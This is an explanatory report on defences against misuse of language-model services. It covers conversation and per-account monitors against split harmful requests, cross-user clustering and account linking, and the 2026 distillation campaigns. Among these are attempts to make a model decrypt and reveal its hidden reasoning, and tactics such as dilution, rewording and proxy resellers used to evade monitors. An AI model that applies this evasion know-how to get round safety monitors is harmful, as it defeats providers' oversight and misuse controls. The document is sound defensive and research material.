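The simplest cohort is a single conversation. When the user sends a message, a sequential monitor works as follows:

1. The system adds the message to the stored conversation.
2. A separate model reads the whole conversation and judges where it is heading.
3. If the conversation looks harmful, the service refuses the message or ends the session. Otherwise the main model answers, and its answer joins the record.

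*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) applies this design to picture stories that are hateful only as a whole. Its monitor checks the accumulated prompts before each new image, and the paper reports high detection with very few false positives. Other monitors respond less abruptly. The one in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) advises the main model on how to answer, and the one in *THRD* (2026) raises the next turn's risk score if an answer has partly helped with something harmful.

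Rereading everything is expensive. Over 50 messages of equal length, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 messages' worth of text. Reading only the last few messages is cheaper but loses the earlier ones. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, instead keep a running memory of the conversation as a list of numbers. A small encoder converts each new message into numbers, and a recurrent network updates the memory:

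*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ · *c*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old memory, *c*ₜ is a proposed new memory based on the old one and the latest message, and *z*ₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to replace. A classifier then takes both the memory and the latest message as input, so that the history does not mask a blatantly harmful message. Each update takes under 20 milliseconds.

On 210 attack conversations and 800 innocent ones, DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two widely used safety classifiers. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If both were 0.84, about 4.2% of innocent conversations would trigger false alarms. Attacks made up a fifth of this test but would be much rarer on a real service. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the same rates would produce about 840 correct alarms and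 42,000 false ones per million conversations.

A monitor of this kind also starts afresh whenever the user opens a new conversation.

### Following one user across conversations

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure how much a divided request helps an attacker and how well a defender can detect it. They define the help, or uplift, as

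uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model − share completed by a weak, unguarded model alone

The test therefore needs questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse. Out of 4,800 generated candidates, 50 multiple-choice biology questions and some cybersecurity questions met these conditions. Attackers who put the biology questions directly to GPT-5 got 1.3% of them right. Splitting the questions into harmless-looking requests raised this to as much as 50.6%.

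The innocent queries in the detection test were parts of related questions that leading models answer freely. Brown and colleagues trained the safety classifier Llama Guard on examples of the attack and had it judge one query at a time. It ranked a random harmful query above a random innocent one 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.76), compared with 50% for guessing.

They then tested two defences that keep a history for each user. A rolling window examines the most recent queries (fewer than 100). A suspicion buffer scores every query, keeps the 30 most suspicious, and has a language model judge those together. The rolling window worked well when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but when more harmless queries were mixed in, they pushed the evidence out of the window. The buffer retained more of it. Judging the buffer instead of single queries raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 for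 the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama-3-70B.

These AUCs summarize performance across all thresholds, so they do not give a detection rate at a particular false positive rate. Dilution increased false positives considerably even with the buffer. One likely reason is that the buffer keeps the highest-scoring queries from a long history. If innocent scores follow a normal distribution, the top 30 of 400 average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while a user who has sent only 30 queries has all of them in the buffer, so their expected average is the mean. A provider would need to compare heavy users with other heavy users.

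Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the messages look. Experts first list the components that each kind of misuse requires. For each conversation, a model reads the assistant's answers and marks every component as supplied (1) or not (0). The system combines these marks into an inventory for the account:

inventory = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

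A component stays marked once any conversation has supplied it, and repeated or irrelevant conversations add nothing to the inventory. The system raises an alarm when the inventory covers a set fraction of any list.

In 336 test scenarios, Magnet detected 75.0% of attacks. A model that judged each conversation separately detected 44.6%, and one that judged the 20 most suspicious messages together detected 72.0%. All three had a precision of about 95%. Magnet's small advantage over the 20-message method grew when an attacker filled the history with copies of one conversation. With 25 copies, Magnet detected 66% of attacks, while the 20-message method detected 43%.

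The test covered only two kinds of misuse and assumed that each attacker had one account. Magnet also can't detect misuse that no expert has listed, and because its inventory is permanent, it could eventually flag innocent specialists. Suppose each of a security instructor's conversations has a 1% chance of supplying any given component on a list of five, independently, and three different components trigger an alarm. The instructor would have a 0.8% chance of triggering it within ten conversations and a 74% chance within 100.

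*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a benchmark of 26 attacks, 14 clearly innocent cases and 14 innocent cases that resemble attacks, and reports false alarms on the last group separately. In a second version of the benchmark, another model reworded the suspicious conversations so that, where possible, a monitor reading them one at a time no longer flagged them.

| What the monitor reads | Attacks detected | Attacks detected after rewording | Innocent lookalikes flagged |
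|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| All conversations in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The full history always fit within the model's limit, so the monitor that read everything missed attacks because of dilution, not missing text. Selecting messages improved detection and reduced false alarms. However, the sample was small, and three false alarms in 14 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 51%. The rewording was also designed to evade the monitor that reads conversations separately, so an attack designed to evade the 50-message selection might succeed more often.

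### Clustering conversations across users

A history for each account cannot reveal what several accounts are doing together. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe, looks for patterns across all of them:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done.
2. An encoder converts the summaries into points, and a method called k-means groups them. It assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
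3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. The system arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts explore on a map.

One of Clio's clusters contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to generate sexually explicit role-play. Because Clio compares meanings, it grouped several attempts that a search for matching text would have missed. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

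These accounts were all asking for much the same thing, but Clio would probably put the robot builder's questions about batteries, motors and sensors in different clusters. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They use its clusters as leads for human investigators and take no automatic action based on them alone.

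A newer system clusters requests as they arrive and can refuse them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed it for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming over many steps. For each request, it does the following:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the conversation so far a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An encoder converts the conversation into a point. The system adds it to the cluster with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
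3. The cluster stores suspicious conversations from all accounts, leaving out duplicates.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or if several moderately suspicious conversations have accumulated in the cluster, a second model reads the strongest evidence together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation, and the second model processes only a small share of requests, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

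With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 innocent ones, a ratio of 1 to 100, the system detected 65.8% of campaigns and refused at least one request in 1.47% of innocent conversations, or about 400. The best ordinary monitor detected 55% of campaigns at the same false positive rate. When the ratio was 1 to 10, the system detected 81% to 87% of campaigns with a false positive rate of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the ordinary monitor detected 75% with a rate of 2.7%. A campaign counted as detected if the system refused any of its requests, so detection did not necessarily stop it.

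Six testers with full access to the system attacked it for two months. They found they could delay the review by making related requests different enough to fall into neighbouring clusters, so Brown and colleagues let the second model draw on several related clusters. The system also caught people who tried to trick the model directly, because they reused variants of the same trick across accounts.

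### Training an encoder to recognise a shared purpose

Liao and colleagues address the weakness of topic clusters by basing similarity on the task a request serves. They trained a small text encoder much as Chen and colleagues trained theirs for images, but each matching pair was two different requests that served the same task, and the non-matching examples were requests for other tasks.

The encoder was tested on reworded requests from tasks it had not seen. A request's ten nearest neighbours included 64.9% of the other requests for the same task, compared with 53.0% before this training. The best general-purpose encoder, more than 25 times as large, found 58.8%.

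The encoder handled unrelated traffic well. In a store that included 50,000 real user queries, a request's nearest neighbour belonged to the same task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when five similar-looking requests from other tasks were added for each request tested. Harmful tasks were harder to separate from lookalikes than innocent tasks were. When more competing tasks were added as well, the tested encoders found a correct nearest neighbour for only 51% to 62% of harmful requests.

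A safety model reads the new request together with its neighbours to decide whether to raise an alarm. Qwen3-8B detected 52.1% of harmful requests with one neighbour and 74.1% with five. With five, 91.3% of its alarms were correct, though that share would probably be much lower on a real service, where harmful requests are rarer. Liao and colleagues also warn that the system might combine unrelated innocent requests into something that looks harmful.

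### Innocent users who need the same answers

Students and security researchers often ask for the same information as attackers. Clio showed that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers wrongly flagged several groups of ordinary programming questions related to security or networking. The 2026 clustering monitor's 1.47% false positive rate is weak evidence of how often it would flag such users. The innocent traffic in its test came from general programming and web tasks, and the test classed security training exercises as misuse, so a student working through them would have counted as an attacker.

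Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculate how far a provider can protect itself when innocent users want the same answers and the attacker's accounts cannot be linked. Suppose a task requires four answers, and ten innocent users ask for each one. The provider recognises every relevant request but can't tell which of the 11 people asking for an answer will combine it with the other three. To be sure of stopping the attack, the provider must refuse all 11 requests for one of the answers, including ten innocent ones. If it does this only some of the time, at random, the attack succeeds with probability

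1 − *B* / *D*

where *B* is the average number of innocent requests refused and *D* is the number that complete protection would cost, here ten. If the provider is willing to refuse 1% of the 40 innocent requests, *B* is 0.4 and the attack succeeds 96% of the time. Within these assumptions, no better model or statistic can improve on this.

If innocent customers send such requests from long-standing accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the provider can do better by treating new accounts more strictly. But this advantage disappears if the attacker can retry and learn from refusals, as OARS does with images. In one experiment, learning from refusals raised the attacker's success rate from 47.2% to 99.4%.

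Sun and colleagues also tested ten defence policies, including an adaptation of the clustering monitor, on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. On task families that the defences had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

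The clustering monitor did better in its designers' test probably because few innocent users there resembled the attackers. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need more evidence or controls, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or limits on how customers can use the model's answers. Links between accounts are also central to detecting coordinated copying of models.

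### The privacy cost

All these defences require the provider to keep and analyse conversations that users may consider private. For general research, Clio has four safeguards. The model omits private details when it summarises conversations and again when it describes clusters. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster description that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. But *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since studied how to extract private information from such summaries.

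When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size, which would hide a campaign run from a handful of accounts. It also turns off the final check. A small number of authorised staff can see the results and trace them to individual accounts, because Anthropic can't ban an account without identifying it.

Defences that search old requests also need to keep a long history. Liao and colleagues note that a provider would have to set rules for consent, access and retention. A shared history might also leak information about other customers through refusals, as Debenedetti and colleagues showed for Blacklight. The leak would be harder to exploit here, because a refusal could also result from the request itself or from the customer's own history.

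## The distillation campaigns of 2026 and the linking of accounts

In 2026, the leading US AI companies accused Chinese competitors of copying their models through thousands of accounts at once. Their reports describe real attacks of the kind that defeats a detector that monitors one account at a time. Nearly all the figures come from the companies, which also decided what to leave out.

### The disclosures in order

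In February, Google reported that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told the US Congress in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

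The White House made the same accusation in April. In a memo quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

A larger case came to light in June. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June. In the letter, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

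In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

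Anthropic said in a threat report the same month that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Some people who thought they were using Kimi were therefore getting answers from Claude.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes events in July. The attackers wanted the model's protected reasoning, which it writes before it answers. OpenAI hides this text from customers but gives them an encrypted copy to send back with their next request, so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The attackers tried to get a model in another conversation to decrypt the text and write it out. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fit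 this pattern. Further investigation revealed related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI had fully disrupted by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

By November, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week and that such activity had increased considerably over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

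### How much each account sent

The following averages are the number of requests divided by the number of accounts. They are approximate because the companies gave most of their totals as "over" or "almost" a given figure.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | not known |
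| Alibaba, 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 5.6 |
| Peak of the campaign against OpenAI, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

At four requests per user, a detector that needs 50 earlier queries from the same account could not have judged any of the requests, unless the users also sent many others. PRADA, which needs more than 100 distances to start, would not have started on the average account in Moonshot's relay either. Those accounts sent about 39 requests a week, close to the 33 that a typical user sent in the ChatGPT logs that Khilar studied, so their volume did not distinguish them from ordinary users.

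The Alibaba accounts were much busier, at about 180 requests a week. To bring that rate down to 33, Alibaba would have needed about 136,000 accounts instead of 25,000. At $1 each, the extra accounts would cost about $111,000. If each one needed a $20 monthly subscription, they would cost $2.2 million a month.

Averages can also hide big differences between accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges in the earlier campaign. Even if it used 999, each account averaged about 3,400 exchanges, five times the average for the three companies together.

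The 4,000 users at OpenAI's July peak sent more than enough requests for the provider to test the users statistically as one cohort, but it has to identify which users belong in that cohort.

### Signals that connect accounts

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that looks harmless on its own. It tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

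DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was load balancing, which means spreading work over many accounts so that none becomes overloaded or conspicuous. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This was a sign of coordination because, although many honest customers switch to a new model quickly, thousands of unrelated customers seldom do so at the same time.

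Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises several further indicators from the US agencies. The table combines them with Anthropic's. The innocent explanations in the last column are illustrative.

| Signal | Reported by | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt structure and narrow focus | Anthropic | A company that runs one product on the model |
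| Synchronised timing | Anthropic, agencies | Students with the same deadline |
| Shared payment method | Anthropic | Staff whose employer pays |
| Related network addresses | Anthropic | People in one office or university |
| Use around the clock, without idle periods | Agencies | A customer whose AI agents work overnight |
| New subscription that quickly reaches its usage limit | Agencies | A heavy user who has just left a competitor |
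| Unusual ratio of subscription use to API use | Agencies | A developer who tests by hand and then automates |
| Sudden change in identifying metadata | Agencies | A traveller, or anyone with a new computer |

(The API is the interface through which customers' software sends requests, as opposed to the chat app.)

Each signal is weak alone, so a provider would want to combine them, but this helps less if the signals tend to occur together in innocent accounts. Suppose 5% of innocent accounts share a payment method with others, 5% share a network address and 5% share a prompt structure. If these were independent, only 0.0125% of innocent accounts would show all three, or 1,250 on a service with ten million innocent accounts. But an employer that pays for its staff's accounts also tends to put them on one network and give them the same prompts. If half of the accounts with a shared payment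 method also share a network address, and half of those share a prompt structure, the figure rises to 1.25%, or 125,000 accounts.

The July campaign against OpenAI was probably easier to recognise than this. Hardly any honest customer asks a model to decrypt and transcribe hidden reasoning, so even one such request is strong evidence of an attack. OpenAI could start from the 4,000 users who had made these requests and look for others connected to them.

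### SynchroTrap

The companies have not published the algorithms they use to link accounts. Social networks faced the same problem earlier, and a documented system from that field shows how linking can work. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which Facebook and Instagram used to find groups of accounts that spread spam or sold fake followers.

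Such accounts have to do similar things at similar times. The people who run them own a limited number of computers and network addresses, and their customers pay them to promote particular pages. SynchroTrap looks for the resulting overlap:

1. It records every action as an account, a time and an object. The object may be the page that the account "liked" or the network address from which it uploaded a photo.
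2. Actions by two accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour.
3. For each pair of accounts, the system divides the number of matches by the number of different actions the two took between them.
4. It links every pair whose result exceeds a threshold. Accounts that are connected by links, directly or through other accounts, form a group.

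The similarity in the third step is

sim(*A*, *B*) = *m* / (*a* + *b* − *m*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of actions by the two accounts and *m* is the number of matches. It ranges from 0, when nothing matches, to 1, when everything does.

Suppose four accounts, A to D, upload photos from the same network address during one week. Account D also uploads at three other times, when the others are inactive.

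| Account | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:05 | 14:10 | 20:00 | 11:15 | – | – |
| B | 9:20 | 14:30 | 20:10 | – | 8:05 | – |
| C | 9:40 | 14:45 | – | – | 8:30 | 16:00 |
| D | 9:10 | – | – | – | – | – |

A and B each took four actions, of which three match, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. B and C also score 0.6. A and C have only two matches and score 2/6, or 0.33. D matches each of the others once and scores 1/7, or 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the system links A to B and B to C, which puts all three in one group even though A and C score below the threshold, and leaves D out.

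Grouping accounts through intermediaries is well suited to catching an attacker who gives each account a slightly different workload, but one mistaken link can merge an innocent group with a malicious one.

Comparing every pair of accounts would take far too long on a large network, since ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. SynchroTrap therefore compares only accounts that share an object. It also processes the data a day at a time and adds up the counts afterwards.

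In one month, the system found 1,156 large campaigns involving more than two million malicious accounts, an average of more than 1,700 per campaign. Cao and colleagues report a precision above 99%, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts was innocent. That is very good, but wrongly flagging 1% of two million accounts would affect 20,000 people. Precision also doesn't measure how many campaigns the system missed.

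### Applying the method to a language model

On a model service, the action would be a request, and the object could be a prompt template, a payment card or a network address. Timing alone would not be enough to link accounts, because busy accounts overlap even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated accounts are each active in a random 5% of the hours in a week, about 2.6% of their combined active hours coincide. If each is active half the time, a third coincide. If both run around the clock, all of them coincide, so without a shared object, every pair of customers with continuously running software would look like part of a campaign.

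The object also has to be unusual, especially when each account sends only a few requests. Suppose 4,000 innocent customers use the same popular template, each at four random times over two days. With a threshold of 0.5 and a window of an hour, two accounts need three matches to be linked. About 1.4% of pairs would reach this by chance. Because 4,000 accounts form about eight million pairs, there would be roughly 110,000 false links, enough to join almost all of these customers into one group.

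Watching for longer solves much of this problem. If the same customers continue at the same rate for a week, each sends 14 requests, a pair needs ten matches to be linked, and the expected number of false links falls to about 30. Cao and colleagues therefore look for accounts that act together over a sustained period, but a provider that waits a week keeps answering the attackers' requests in the meantime. The provider can act sooner if the accounts share a rarer object, such as OpenAI's extraction pattern.

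Published detectors for model copying, such as Khilar's hollowed selection, compare accounts by the topics of their queries. The provider's private records add evidence those detectors lack, such as a shared payment card, which links two accounts no matter what they ask about.

### How the campaigns avoided detection

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies it accused got around this by using proxy services, which buy access through many accounts and resell it. The US agencies call some of these services "transfer stations". When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

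This mixing is dilution, but it costs a reseller much less than it would cost a lone attacker, because the reseller's customers pay for the requests that serve as cover traffic.

It also makes a link between accounts harder to interpret. Two accounts that share a payment card and a network address may belong to the same reseller but serve unrelated people. In that case, the link correctly identifies the reseller but doesn't show the purpose of the requests.

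A campaign can also reduce the similarity between its accounts by varying when they act. This is easy for someone collecting training data, because the answers are just as useful a day later. It is much harder for a company that relays live customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, because those customers expect an answer within seconds. The content of these requests does look natural, because real people wrote them.

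The agencies also describe campaigns that split their requests among the AI companies' own services, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface. Some aggregators automatically remove information about the user. If one route blocks a campaign, the campaign's software switches to another. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's mixture of account types made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

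Dividing a campaign among providers weakens the evidence that each one holds. Suppose four providers have equal traffic and the attacker sends each a quarter of the requests. The attack's share of each provider's traffic is then a quarter of what it would have been at a single provider, and the average differs from normal by a quarter as many standard errors. Pooling all four providers' data would double that number of standard errors, because the cohort would be four times as large, but it would still be half of what one provider would have measured if it had received the whole campaign.

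### Bans, identity checks and shared indicators

All the companies ban accounts, and they appear to have become faster at it. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). At the Alibaba campaign's average pace, an attacker could collect about 53,000 exchanges in two hours. That is a tiny fraction of the campaign's 28.8 million exchanges, but more than 30 times the 1,640 answers that noticeably improved a small model in Khilar's experiment. Bans therefore need to be combined with some obstacle to opening new accounts, or the attacker can collect another 53,000 exchanges the same day.

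Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that fraudsters had exploited most often. OpenAI strengthened its controls on new accounts and expanded its monitoring for related networks. The agencies recommend stronger identity verification throughout the industry. Such measures make accounts more expensive for attackers to obtain.

The providers also exchange indicators, such as details that identify an account network. Anthropic shares them with other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities, and says that industry partners who had seen the same actors helped confirm some of its attributions. OpenAI gave its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to government channels. Sharing an indicator can be more useful than pooling traffic, because if one company confirms that a network address belongs to a campaign,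 another can look it up instead of searching for a faint statistical shift. But a mistaken indicator would spread in the same way, and an innocent customer could lose access to several services at once.

### Making the answers less useful

The US agencies recommend that providers secretly change their answers to suspected copiers. A provider could shorten the reasoning, vary the style, or reach the same correct conclusion by different routes, so that the answers make less consistent training data. It could also send the requests to a weaker model.

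A banned attacker knows that it needs a new account, while one that receives worse answers may keep paying for them. But the agencies also report that the accused companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers are less likely to run such checks, so one who mistakenly gets a weaker model for a month may conclude that the product is bad, whereas a wrongly banned customer can at least complain.

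In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described a different approach that concentrates on protecting Claude's reasoning, which is particularly valuable as training data. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* gives the details. API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer alter certain earlier parts of a conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older models with weaker protections can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the encrypted reasoning. Two classifiers screen for attempts to extract the text of the reasoning. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive.

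Anthropic estimates that these measures cut the data that copiers harvested by 90% to 99%. The company measured this itself and can only count extraction that it recognises, so the figure would leave out any data taken by methods its classifiers miss.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

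These protections work on each request separately, but they also make it easier to detect a campaign by examining its requests together. If attempts succeed independently at the reported rates, collecting 10,000 pieces of earlier reasoning would have taken about 18,500 attempts before the protections and would now take five million. Every failed attempt is a suspicious request that the provider can link to an account, a card or an address.

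Hiding a model's reasoning does not stop anyone from training on its ordinary answers. OpenAI compared student models trained on the exact reasoning with others trained only on what customers see, which includes summaries of the reasoning. After the first stage of training, the students with exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, they stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and fell behind with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Hiding the reasoning therefore removes an advantage, but copying can still be useful.

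Stronger defences at one company may also shift distillation to other companies. IBTimes UK cites a report by *The Information*, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser at the time. If so, Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99% overstates the overall reduction in copying.

### How many innocent customers are affected

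Anthropic has published one false positive rate, which The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports as less than 0.1%. The rate is for the two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a rate for the systems that link accounts, where a mistake can make a customer lose the whole account instead of one answer.

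The number of bans does not show whether the banned accounts belonged almost entirely to attackers or included many ordinary customers. Suppose a provider with ten million innocent accounts ran a linking system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each week. It would flag 10,000 innocent accounts, which is within the range OpenAI reports for the accounts it acts against each week.

Measuring the rate would be difficult even for a provider that wanted to publish it. Khilar simulated campaigns and added them to ordinary traffic, so he knew which accounts belonged to them, but a provider never knows whether a given week of traffic is free of attacks. It could ask people to review a random sample of the linked groups, much as social networks check accounts by hand. However, a reviewer who sees 50 similar accounts with a shared payment card may be no better than Khilar's detector at telling a copying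 campaign from a firm that tests models for its clients.

### Denials and the evidence for attribution

Evidence that accounts act together does not show who controls them or whether anyone trained a model on the answers. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, and that metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. If Anthropic's description is accurate, these links are much stronger evidence than similar prompts or shared payment cards. But outsiders can't check them, because Anthropic has not published the records.

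OpenAI has disclosed less. It attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot but does not give the cluster's size. It also says it is unclear whether all the operators belonged to one actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI declined to give more information, citing security.

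The US agencies' advisory adds official support, but its account of which models were copied and when cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, both after that period, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or made a mistake in the dates.

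Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the US allegations lacked a factual and legal basis and described distillation as a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic itself says that distillation has legitimate uses, so the dispute is over whether these companies used fraudulent accounts to distill models without permission.

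The accusers also have something to gain. They compete with the accused companies, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Even so, they are unlikely to have invented the accusations entirely, because two competing US companies separately linked Moonshot to attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Their agreement is still weaker support than a shared set of records would be, since the companies exchange information about these campaigns and may have influenced each other's conclusions.

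The benefit of the copying is even harder to establish. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News, in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not put a precise number on them. Investigators can learn from an account network how many answers its operators collected, but they would need the training data, which the accused companies hold, to learn what those answers contributed to a finished model.
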